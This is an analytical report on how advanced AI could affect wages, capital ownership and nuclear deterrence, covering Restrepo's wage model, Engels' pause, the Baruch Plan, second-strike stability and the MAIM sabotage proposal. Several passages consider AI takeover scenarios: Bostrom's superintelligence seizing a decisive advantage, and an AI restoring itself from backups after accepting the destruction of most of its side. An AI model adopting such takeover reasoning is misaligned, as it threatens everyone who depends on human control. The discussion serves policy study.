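In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises. But he objects to their unstated assumptions that humans will go on owning most of the capital, that they will be able to make sensible decisions about it in a world of far more capable machines, and that everyone will respect their property claims indefinitely, even claims to whole galaxies. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared such confidence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

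The first premise is doubtful if AI systems can own property. The highest returns would go to the systems that invested best, and if those systems kept what they earned, the human share would shrink towards zero. If the law forbade them to own anything, human owners would still depend on AI to manage their wealth. Mowshowitz adds that societies have often taken property from rich groups that could no longer defend it, and humans would be such a group.

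Thompson also finds it odd that AI would become so capable yet remain under human control and the property law of 2025. He expects ideas about property to change considerably if abundance arrives. This could benefit many people if the public decided that nobody should own a galaxy, or only a few if those who controlled the machines stopped recognising other people's claims.

Mowshowitz's objection is very strong against predictions about the distant heirs of today's shareholders. It is weaker against predictions about the first decades of automation, when courts, company registers and shareholders might work much as they do now. British landowners kept their estates through the Industrial Revolution, although wealth and political power gradually moved to the middle class.

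Mowshowitz does not consider unequal wealth bad in itself. He would happily accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times his present wealth, even if other people owned galaxies. He does take seriously the concern that great wealth becomes power over others.

### How wages can hold up while labour's share vanishes

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won’t be Missed* (2025) works out what people would earn if AI could do all economically valuable work. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has sat on an advisory council for Anthropic since May 2025. In his model, computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Computers can do any job, but each job uses computing power that could have produced something else.

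A worker is then worth the computing power that he or she saves. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work would take computing power that could otherwise produce $40 of output, the nurse earns $40 an hour. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, output becomes a simple sum:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everything people do, and A is the output per unit of computing power. Workers as a group earn A × H, and their share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). If A is 1 and H is 100, workers earn 100 however large Q is. Their share falls from 50% when Q is 100 to 10% when Q is 900 and 1% when Q is 9,900. Nobody's pay has fallen, but nearly all the growth has gone to the owners of computing power.

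Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what such a group had produced in the old economy. If the new economy paid them less than that, moving would raise total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved.

Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if production needs other scarce inputs, because the workers in the zone would have to outbid data centres and robot factories for land and energy. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. But a worker who owns no land might not share in that increase. The guarantee also covers workers only as a group, so some may lose heavily while others gain.

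Some work might still be done entirely by people. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. People may keep the supplementary jobs because employing them costs less than the computing power needed to replace them, but the cost of that computing power still limits their pay. Thompson would reject the underlying assumption that enough computing power can make up for any lack of a human touch.

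Wages stay flat in the basic model because A settles at a fixed level. In an extended version, AI also does scientific research, which makes both computing power and human work more productive. Restrepo's equations then imply that wages grow too, though more slowly than output. If computing power grows by 10% a year and the parameter for how quickly ideas become harder to find is 2, wages grow by 5% a year, doubling about every 14 years, and output grows by 15% a year. Labour's share still shrinks towards zero. Trammell and Patel later added a note that wages may be very high under full automation.

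Restrepo's figures also suggest that the fall in labour's share could take some time. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. On those estimates, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would take between 16 and 23 years to match them. But copying a person's work may take far less computing power than a brain uses, and AI already does some jobs on ordinary chips.

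How the transition unfolds matters to workers as much as where it ends. If AI can do jobs before there is enough computing power to do them cheaply, firms automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but the software is missing, wages can rise and fall abruptly. Workers whose skills are the last ones production still needs earn a large premium, which disappears once software can do their remaining tasks.

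Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a harsher result for some workers. In their model, people build AI, which replaces one group of workers in the rest of the economy. Wages fall in absolute terms for the workers AI can replace, because they compete with a product that keeps getting cheaper. Wages for the engineers and researchers needed to build AI grow faster than the economy. For workers who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to build it, perhaps including doctors and teachers, pay grows in line with total output. Average pay could therefore rise while a large group became poorer.

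### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery was no threat to workers. By 1821 he had concluded that it often harmed them (Krugman 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*). The historical record gives his later view some support.

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compares British output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

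| Period | Growth of output per worker | Growth of the real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Capital's share of income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the middle of the nineteenth, and the profit rate doubled. Wages then began to rise with output, but someone who started work in 1780 would have died long before that. Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew to 2.8 times its original level and the real wage to 2.5 times, so workers eventually received most of their share of the gains.

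Allen explains both phases with one mechanism. The new technology increased the demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. Capitalists did nearly all the saving and invested their profits in more machines. By the middle of the century, the supply of capital had caught up with the technology, and further investment raised wages because the machines needed workers. Under full automation, investment would continue but would no longer create that demand for workers.

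Other historians dispute the pause itself. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's figures, which would make workers the main winners. Allen does not consider either of Clark's series an improvement on the older ones. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output per worker but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true if the prices of what workers bought rose faster than the prices of what they made. Crafts attributes the disappointing wage growth to slow productivity growth, and concludes that the period is not a clear case of machines sharply reducing labour's share. The period is therefore reasonable evidence that wages can lag for decades, but whether machines caused the lag is disputed.

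### Evidence from the labour market so far

In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) treat AI as a separate kind of capital in the American economy. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI and a bundle of skilled workers and their equipment. An elasticity below 1 means the two are complements, so more AI should make skilled workers more valuable. In their model, halving the price of AI capital raises output by about 1% and slightly widens the gap between skilled and unskilled wages.

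This estimate does not compare all capital with all labour, so it doesn't fit directly into the formula at the start of the section. AI accounts for only about 2.4% of the income of its bundle. Data on AI chips cover too few years, so Luduvice and Pinheiro represented AI by investment in computers and related equipment. Their result mostly shows that past computing hardware worked well alongside skilled people, and is weak evidence about recent systems that can write software or answer customers by themselves.

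Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford examined American payroll data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same jobs did not see the same decline. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they put the gap for young workers at 19%.

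Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2025) found that firms adopting AI tended to increase total employment, even in occupations that seemed easy to automate. Both results may be correct, because a firm that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from competitors, which then employ fewer people. It may also hire more people with experience and fewer beginners.

Remote work is a competing explanation for the Stanford result. Many of the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, are also easy to do from home, and beginners learn a great deal from colleagues who sit near them. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023) that software engineers received more feedback on their work when their team sat together. A company whose staff work at home may therefore find beginners harder to train and prefer to hire experienced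 people, which would hurt young workers in exposed jobs even if AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested this by leaving out occupations that people can easily do remotely, and the decline remained. The timing also favours AI as the explanation, since remote work spread in 2020 and the decline began after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But technology companies had hired unusually many people in 2021, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so a delayed effect of remote work or an ordinary downturn in hiring could have begun at about the same time. The amount of work done at home has been fairly stable since 2023, so its effect on hiring should level off. If AI is responsible, the gap should keep growing as the systems improve, and the decline should spread to older workers and to jobs that people do in an office.

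## What did nuclear deterrence prevent, and would it hold against an AI leader?

Workers who own no capital would have little to bargain with once machines could replace them. A country that falls behind in AI may be in a stronger position than those workers if it has nuclear weapons, because even a far richer country has to be careful in dealing with it. Nuclear weapons are also the closest precedent for a technology that one country had first and might have used to rule the others.

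### The American monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, dropped two on Japan that August, and remained the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The United States did not use its monopoly to dominate the world. It did not even get its way in Europe, where communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and Stalin began a blockade of West Berlin that June that lasted almost a year.

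Bostrom discusses these years in *Superintelligence* when he asks whether the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would use it. He thought the United States may have had such an advantage, or could have got one. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Some prominent intellectuals, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured this kind of hard line. A gentler option was to offer to give up its nuclear monopoly in return for a strong international government.

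Bostrom wrote that a human organisation might hold back from a takeover because it is content with what it has, dislikes large risks, misjudges its chances, can't agree internally, or decides that a takeover is not worth the sacrifices. He expected these reasons to restrain an artificial superintelligence much less, so American nuclear restraint did not reassure him that a machine would also hold back.

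One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that in the early years a crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one bomb, and that until the end of 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry and kill up to 2.7 million people, but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

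The Soviet army was the other practical constraint on the United States, which had cut its own forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years of the end of World War II. If the United States had threatened to bomb Moscow, it would have put Paris at risk of a Soviet invasion.

These limits did not last. The United States had about 300 bombs in 1950 and more than 1,000 in 1953, when the Soviet Union had about 120. The United States still did not attack, so a shortage of bombs can't be the whole explanation. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, rejected a preventive war because bombing alone probably wouldn't make the Soviet government give in and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. By 1953 fear of retaliation, at least against allies within range of Soviet bombers, also discouraged an attack.

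Officials also disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, predicted in 1944 that the lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use what it had. In 1948 he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. A popular joke in Washington held that the Russians did not know how to make a suitcase to deliver a bomb in.

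Bush and Conant were right, but many policymakers shared Groves's confidence. A government that expects to stay ahead for many years has little reason to gamble on a war now. Complacency as well as conscience may therefore have kept the peace, so the episode is a poor guide to how a leader would behave if it knew it was about to lose its advantage.

The bomb was also a disappointing tool of persuasion. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would give him leverage over the Soviets, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that he turned to cooperation after it failed to help. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour, and found that nuclear-armed states did not succeed significantly more often than others.

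### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried a version of Bostrom's gentler course. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and run every facility that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still build power stations, using fuel the Authority supplied in a form the consultants wrongly believed was unusable in weapons.

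They also wanted the Authority to spread its plants across several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed, each side would have some of the facilities and none would start far ahead. Fearon's remedy for commitment problems is similar, since it gives a rival part of the technology itself. The proposal also came closer to shared gains than anything in the arms race that followed, because many people then expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity and new medicines.

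President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch added to it "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources to come first, with the United States giving up its bombs only in a later stage. Five days after his speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance.

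Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. He said Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check that the Soviet Union had stopped work on a bomb. On 31 December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had no chance of being adopted because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

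Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The more basic obstacle, they write, was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to spying and perhaps attack. The Department of Energy adds that American officials considered the bomb a necessary counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Even with a monopoly on the bomb, the United States felt too insecure to give it up without guarantees that the Soviet Union considered intolerable.

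### How second-strike forces produced a stand-off

After 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union both built far more powerful hydrogen bombs, and their total number of warheads passed 10,000 within a decade. But a large arsenal does not deter an attacker who can destroy it before it is used. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, all in known positions, and any missile can destroy one of the enemy's. Whoever fires first disarms the other. In a crisis each would have reason to fire quickly, if only because the other might.

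Now suppose that 20 of each side's missiles are on submarines that nobody can find. A perfect attack on the other 80 still leaves 20 to fire back at the attacker's cities. This ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack is called a second-strike capability. When both sides have it, neither gains by starting a war, because the side attacked first can still destroy the other. This stand-off is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

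States have secured this ability in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. Russia and China also move some of their missiles on trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone. Each carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, so even killing the country's leaders would not reliably prevent a response.

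### What deterrence prevented

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other in a full-scale war, although they were enemies for more than 40 years. Most scholars think nuclear weapons helped prevent one, but there is no way to test this. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that memories of the Second World War, and satisfaction with its results, would have kept the two powers at peace anyway. Luck helped too. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both governments came close to a war that neither wanted, so the stand-off was less secure than deterrence theory implies.

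Smaller wars continued, and millions of people died in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where at least one superpower fought or armed one of the sides. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) explains why American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States, so nobody would have believed that the country would risk its own cities to stop it. Goldstein and Salib expect the side with the better conventional forces to win such conflicts. Some theorists think that safety from all-out war makes smaller wars more likely.

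Coercion also continued, but on different terms. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes an older view, held by nuclear theorists such as Thomas Schelling, that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a balance of nerves.

A state should accept a risk of nuclear war no greater than the value of what is at stake divided by what it would lose in the war. Suppose a province is worth 5% of what its owner would lose in a nuclear war, and 1% of what a rival that wants it would lose. As a crisis becomes more dangerous, the rival should give way once the risk passes 1%, while the owner can hold out until 5%. Neither figure depends directly on who has more bombs or more money. A state usually cares more about its territory and government than outsiders do, so nuclear weapons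 protect these best.

Deterrence limited how much each side could lose, but it did not entitle either to a share of the other's gains. The American economy is now about 15 times as large as Russia's, and Russia's nuclear arsenal has not narrowed that gap. The stand-off was also expensive. *Atomic Audit* (1998), by Stephen Schwartz and colleagues, estimates that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 prices. Deterrence helped to prevent a winner-take-all outcome, but any sharing of gains had to come about by other means.

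### Would a nearly complete first strike be enough?

If AI left these arsenals intact, a country that led in AI still could not safely attack or overthrow another nuclear power. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, think this is the more likely outcome. They describe three ways AI could in theory remove a rival's ability to retaliate. The leading country might destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the rival's commanders off from their forces, or build defences to stop whatever the rival launched.

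Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that even great progress on these problems would not give a leader what it needs. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), a summary of the interview, gives the example of a first strike that is 95% effective. The table applies several success rates to arsenals of 600 warheads, about the size of China's, and 1,700, roughly the number of long-range warheads Russia keeps deployed.

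| Share of the arsenal destroyed | Left of 600 warheads | Left of 1,700 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 170 |
| 95% | 30 | 85 |
| 99% | 6 | 17 |
| 99.9% | fewer than 1 | about 2 |

Thirty warheads could destroy the centres of most large American cities. The rival might fail to launch some of them, but the attacker could not count on that.

Even with high odds of success against each target, an attacker can have much lower odds of success against all of them. Suppose a rival hides its weapons in ten separate groups, and the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60% chance of disabling all ten. At 99% each, the overall chance is only 90%. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation against the real targets. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where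 all of China's weapons are. The president would have to risk the country on that claim, and nobody could test it beforehand.

Some strategists disagree about how much damage is unacceptable. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing school of thought, influential in the US government, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20 and that the ability to limit the damage is worth having. On this view, a 95% success rate would matter a great deal. Even if no president ordered the attack, a rival that thought it possible would have to take American threats more seriously.

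The damage-limitation school is right that fewer deaths are better, but that doesn't make war attractive to a leader who can stay at peace. A country about to become enormously rich has a lot to lose. In the earlier example based on Drexler's argument, an actor facing a thousandfold expansion needed to be 92% sure of success for a grab to be worthwhile, even though failure only returned it to its starting point. If failure meant losing 30 cities, the actor should demand much better odds. This argument is weaker for a leader who believes that a rival will soon attack or overtake it anyway, since peace then looks dangerous too.

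Deterrence may not apply at all to an AI system acting for itself, because retaliation deters only those who value what it would destroy. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay on how AI might overcome deterrence, points out that an AI could restore its lost copies from backups after a war. It might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the surviving 1% then faced no opposition.

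### Hiding and finding

An arsenal's security depends on how well a state can hide its weapons from rivals trying to find them. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, thinks AI already favours the rivals. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he writes that movement and concealment used to protect submarines and many missiles, but that AI can combine information from many sources to track them. He adds that no technical advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find a counter.

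AI can also help the side that is hiding. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point predicts that camouflage, decoys and false data will improve along with detection. RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI may serve as a "fog of war machine" and so help deterrence hold, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

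The hider also has the easier task, because it needs only a few of its weapons to survive, while the finder has to succeed against all of them at the same time. The hider can often protect its weapons with simple measures, such as extra decoys or more frequent movement, that don't require AI as good as its rival's.

But the hider can't be sure that its precautions are working. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was better at following Soviet submarines than most people realised, and the Soviets were slow to respond. The advantage was never great enough for a successful first strike, but it shows that one side can fall behind in this contest for years. A government that suspects it has fallen behind may build many more weapons, put them on higher alert, or let junior officers launch them. Each step makes an attack on its arsenal less likely to succeed but an accident more likely, and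 the government may take these steps even if the rival's new capability isn't real.

### Could very fast progress open a window?

Winter-Levy accepts that a fast enough advance could weaken deterrence. If the leader turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals adapt, he says, there will be periods in which an arsenal is vulnerable.

Suppose a threatened state needs three years to change how it protects its weapons. If military technology advances at its usual pace, the state falls three years behind. If AI made research ten times as fast, the state would fall behind by 30 years of progress, about the time between the first atomic bomb and submarines carrying missiles with several warheads each. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that if the United States had acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied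 on bombers, both governments would have had strong reasons to strike first.

A second argument, made by Pimpale (2026) in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is that deterrence has survived because defeating an arsenal costs much more than enlarging it. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the state with the missiles can always afford to stay ahead. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment to about a tenth. If only one side had such AI, its cost of stopping a missile might fall to $1 million, or to $100,000 with a hundredfold saving, while its rival still paid $1 million per missile.

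These arguments show that a window is possible if the leader's armed forces can keep up with its research. But new equipment must still be built, and the people or machines that operate it need practice. If the leader takes two years to put a discovery to use, a rival that notices early needs to save only a year to close the gap. Large building programmes are hard to hide, so they would give rivals that early warning. Winter-Levy is more concerned about progress that others can't see, such as a sudden improvement in how a state analyses the intelligence it already collects.

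Access to AI matters as much here as it did in Davidson's argument about growth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States could probably not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to adapt. Russia has a larger arsenal but very little AI, and the smaller nuclear powers have neither advantage. On this view, an arsenal gives a country time, which helps only if the country can use it to catch up.

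The fear that a nuclear deterrent is about to fail could be as dangerous as its failure. A nuclear state that expected to lose its deterrent would face Fearon's commitment problem, since it could not rely on the AI leader's promises. Pimpale notes that the leader would also have little reason to sign a treaty that protected only the weaker side. The weaker state might then decide to act while its weapons still worked. Goldstein and Salib therefore consider AI that threatens deterrence a grave danger, whoever wins the race. Political leaders can easily reduce this danger by not boasting about wonder weapons.

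### A rival that only grows richer

Suppose the leader never attacks anyone. Its economy doubles every year while its rivals' economies grow at 3%, and after ten years it produces most of the world's output. If a lagging nuclear power threatened to launch its missiles unless the leader slowed down, nobody would believe it. Carrying out the threat would destroy the country that made it, and at no point would another month of the leader's growth justify that.

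The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it broke up in 1991. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats this as evidence that a richer country can outlast a nuclear rival. The breakup is reasonable evidence that an arsenal cannot save a failing economy or political system. But the arms race was only one of several causes, and the United States did not take control of Russia afterwards. Russia lost much of its wealth and influence but kept its independence.

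North Korea is a more extreme case. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic resources but still can't force it to concede on the issues it cares about most. The North Korean government has survived, but most of its people are very poor. Nuclear weapons can guarantee a country's independence without giving its people a share of the wealth that others create.

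A rich leader might instead press for many small concessions. Using the earlier ratio, suppose each demand is worth 0.2% of what the follower would lose in a nuclear war and 0.5% of what the leader would lose. The follower should give in every time, but after 50 demands it has given up 10% of what it would lose in a war. It could try to treat the first demand as a test of all the others, but that would mean risking its cities over something minor. The leader also takes a risk, because it can't know which demand the follower will find intolerable. Greater wealth gives the leader more to lose if it guesses wrong, so growth alone doesn't clearly make a country more willing to risk war.

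Growth can, however, pay for defences. If the leader's economy is 100 times the follower's and each spends 2% of its output on this contest, the leader can counter everything the follower buys, even if countering each weapon costs ten times as much as the weapon itself. Money alone would not be enough. The United States already has 15 times Russia's output, which would more than offset a ten-to-one cost disadvantage, but it still has no reliable defence against Russia's arsenal. Winter-Levy says that a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. But an economy 100 times as large as today's could spend that much every few months and try many approaches at once.

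A follower's existing nuclear arsenal therefore protects it from conquest for as long as the arsenal could survive an attack, and a peaceful leader may be able to shorten that time by growing its economy. The more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons have no such protection unless an ally is willing to risk its own cities for them. To stop the leader before it became so rich, a follower would need a threat it could carry out without destroying itself, and some strategists have proposed sabotaging the leader's AI projects for this purpose.

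## Could AI rivals deter one another, and where does the nuclear analogy fail?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, contains the best-known proposal for deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. They expect great powers to threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that could lead to dominance, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

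### How the threat would work

A state that falls behind in AI has reason to fear that a rival might use superintelligence against other states, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either way, it may decide that its survival depends on stopping the rival's project. It could begin with covert cyberattacks that disrupt model training and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. A government that expects this has less reason to race, because it may lose its project.

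Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a state promises to retaliate after a nuclear attack, when retaliation can no longer save it. Under MAIM, the state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it becomes dangerous. This threat is more believable because carrying it out would directly benefit the state. But the state has to act on a forecast of what the project will become, which could be wrong.

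Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already approaching this situation, and they recommend several measures to keep it stable. States should tell one another in advance how they would respond to different kinds of project, so that a minor attack doesn't unexpectedly start a war. They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They should also let rivals see enough of them to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work.

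Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, with the United States as the leader and China as the follower. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%). The second is that China will then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%). The third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

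Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM works as its supporters predict, with sabotage leading to restraint. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which would lead towards war. These are one researcher's guesses, and he treats the claims as largely independent, but the outcome depends heavily on the American response.

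### Objections to MAIM

Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that MAD has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI has no comparable line. The most obvious candidate is the point when AI systems take over AI research and begin to improve themselves, but this could happen gradually. If AI did 20% of a company's research one year, 35% the next and 50% the year after, no single increase would clearly justify an attack.

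Delaney gives two replies to this objection. An exact line may be unnecessary. Russia, for example, is more cautious because it doesn't know which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its drones. A follower could also show where its limits are by starting with small attacks and escalating. Both replies are reasonable when a state can misjudge one incident and correct its policy before the next. They are weaker if AI progress becomes very fast, because a follower that waits too long may lose the ability to enforce any limit.

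Sabotage also has to hit the right target in time. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that threats of sabotage work only if outsiders can detect a dangerous level of progress and if stopping it would prevent smarter-than-human systems. Spies could probably find a project that used huge amounts of electricity and employed thousands of people. They might miss a sudden improvement in its methods, although Delaney thinks a large one would be surprising given how steady progress has been. He adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so their government might see an American project clearly and still underestimate it.

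Attacking a nuclear power is also far more dangerous than attacking a weaker state. According to a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, available in Russian translation from Minval Politika, Israeli air strikes destroyed the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria. Neither country had nuclear weapons to respond with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. MAIM would require a state to attack one of the most valuable industries of a country that already has thousands of warheads.

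Cyberattacks are a more believable threat, since states already carry them out without going to war, but they may do less damage. A determined government could move its computers underground or spread the work over many sites. Delaney replies that these precautions would take time and money, which might let the follower catch up. Even a false claim of having tampered with a model could make its owner afraid to use it for military purposes. Sabotage short of war could therefore plausibly delay a project by months, but there is much less reason to expect it to hold back a major power for decades.

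China might also decide that it doesn't need to attack. If it can copy American systems quickly, it will never fall far enough behind for the United States to dominate it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). However, a country with fewer chips might be unable to compete even if it had the same models.

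*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to critics by repeating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead permanent. It argues that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so the useful question is how to make the threats less dangerous. Erica Lonergan, writing for Perry World House, instead treats MAIM as an example of hype, especially in the AI industry, about how military AI will affect deterrence.

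Delaney notes that people who accept MAIM would stop short of the strictest protection against hackers, so that rivals could see into American projects and disrupt them without bombing them. People who want the United States to win the race would instead protect data centres as well as possible and threaten severe retaliation. A serious drawback of MAIM is that the weaker security could also expose projects to thieves.

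If MAIM worked, it would stop one state from dominating the others, but it would not give any of them a share of the gains. It would also last only if the state that was behind accepted limits on its own AI. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, it would invite retaliation. Delaney expects that a government worried enough to attack would also be willing to restrain itself in return for an American slowdown, provided each could check on the other.

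### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Both technologies are powerful, hard to control, and have peaceful and military uses. The table compares them on seven points that affect who gains.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | The difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
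| Can rivals see when a state crosses the threshold? | Usually, after a test | Often not | Instability |
| Does a lead compound? | Very little | Possibly, through automated research | Concentration |
| Can the lagging side retaliate securely? | Yes, with hidden weapons | Not with AI alone | Instability |
| Who controls the technology? | States | Mostly private companies | Concentration |
| Is it easy to copy? | No, it needs scarce materials | Yes, once someone has the model | Sharing |
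| Could it act against its owner? | No | Possibly | Instability |
| Are civilian profits large? | No, compared with military costs | Yes | Sharing and instability |

American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test within days, but AI progress is harder to detect. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous new model. If rivals can't tell which projects are dangerous, a leader may build a dangerous model unnoticed, and a frightened follower may attack a harmless project.

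A better AI system might speed up work on its successor and so widen an early lead, whereas having 200 warheads instead of 100 does not make the next 100 much easier to design. This is the main reason to expect more concentration from AI than from nuclear weapons. But RAND researchers suggest that firms or countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they are better at withstanding the accidents and disruption it causes. If so, the leader's advantage would depend partly on how safely it could use its AI.

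Hidden nuclear weapons can guarantee a state the ability to retaliate, but having the second-best AI system does not. A state that is behind in AI therefore has a reason to act early if it fears that both its arsenal and its means of sabotage will stop working. For states without nuclear weapons, this difference between AI and nuclear weapons favours the concentration of power.

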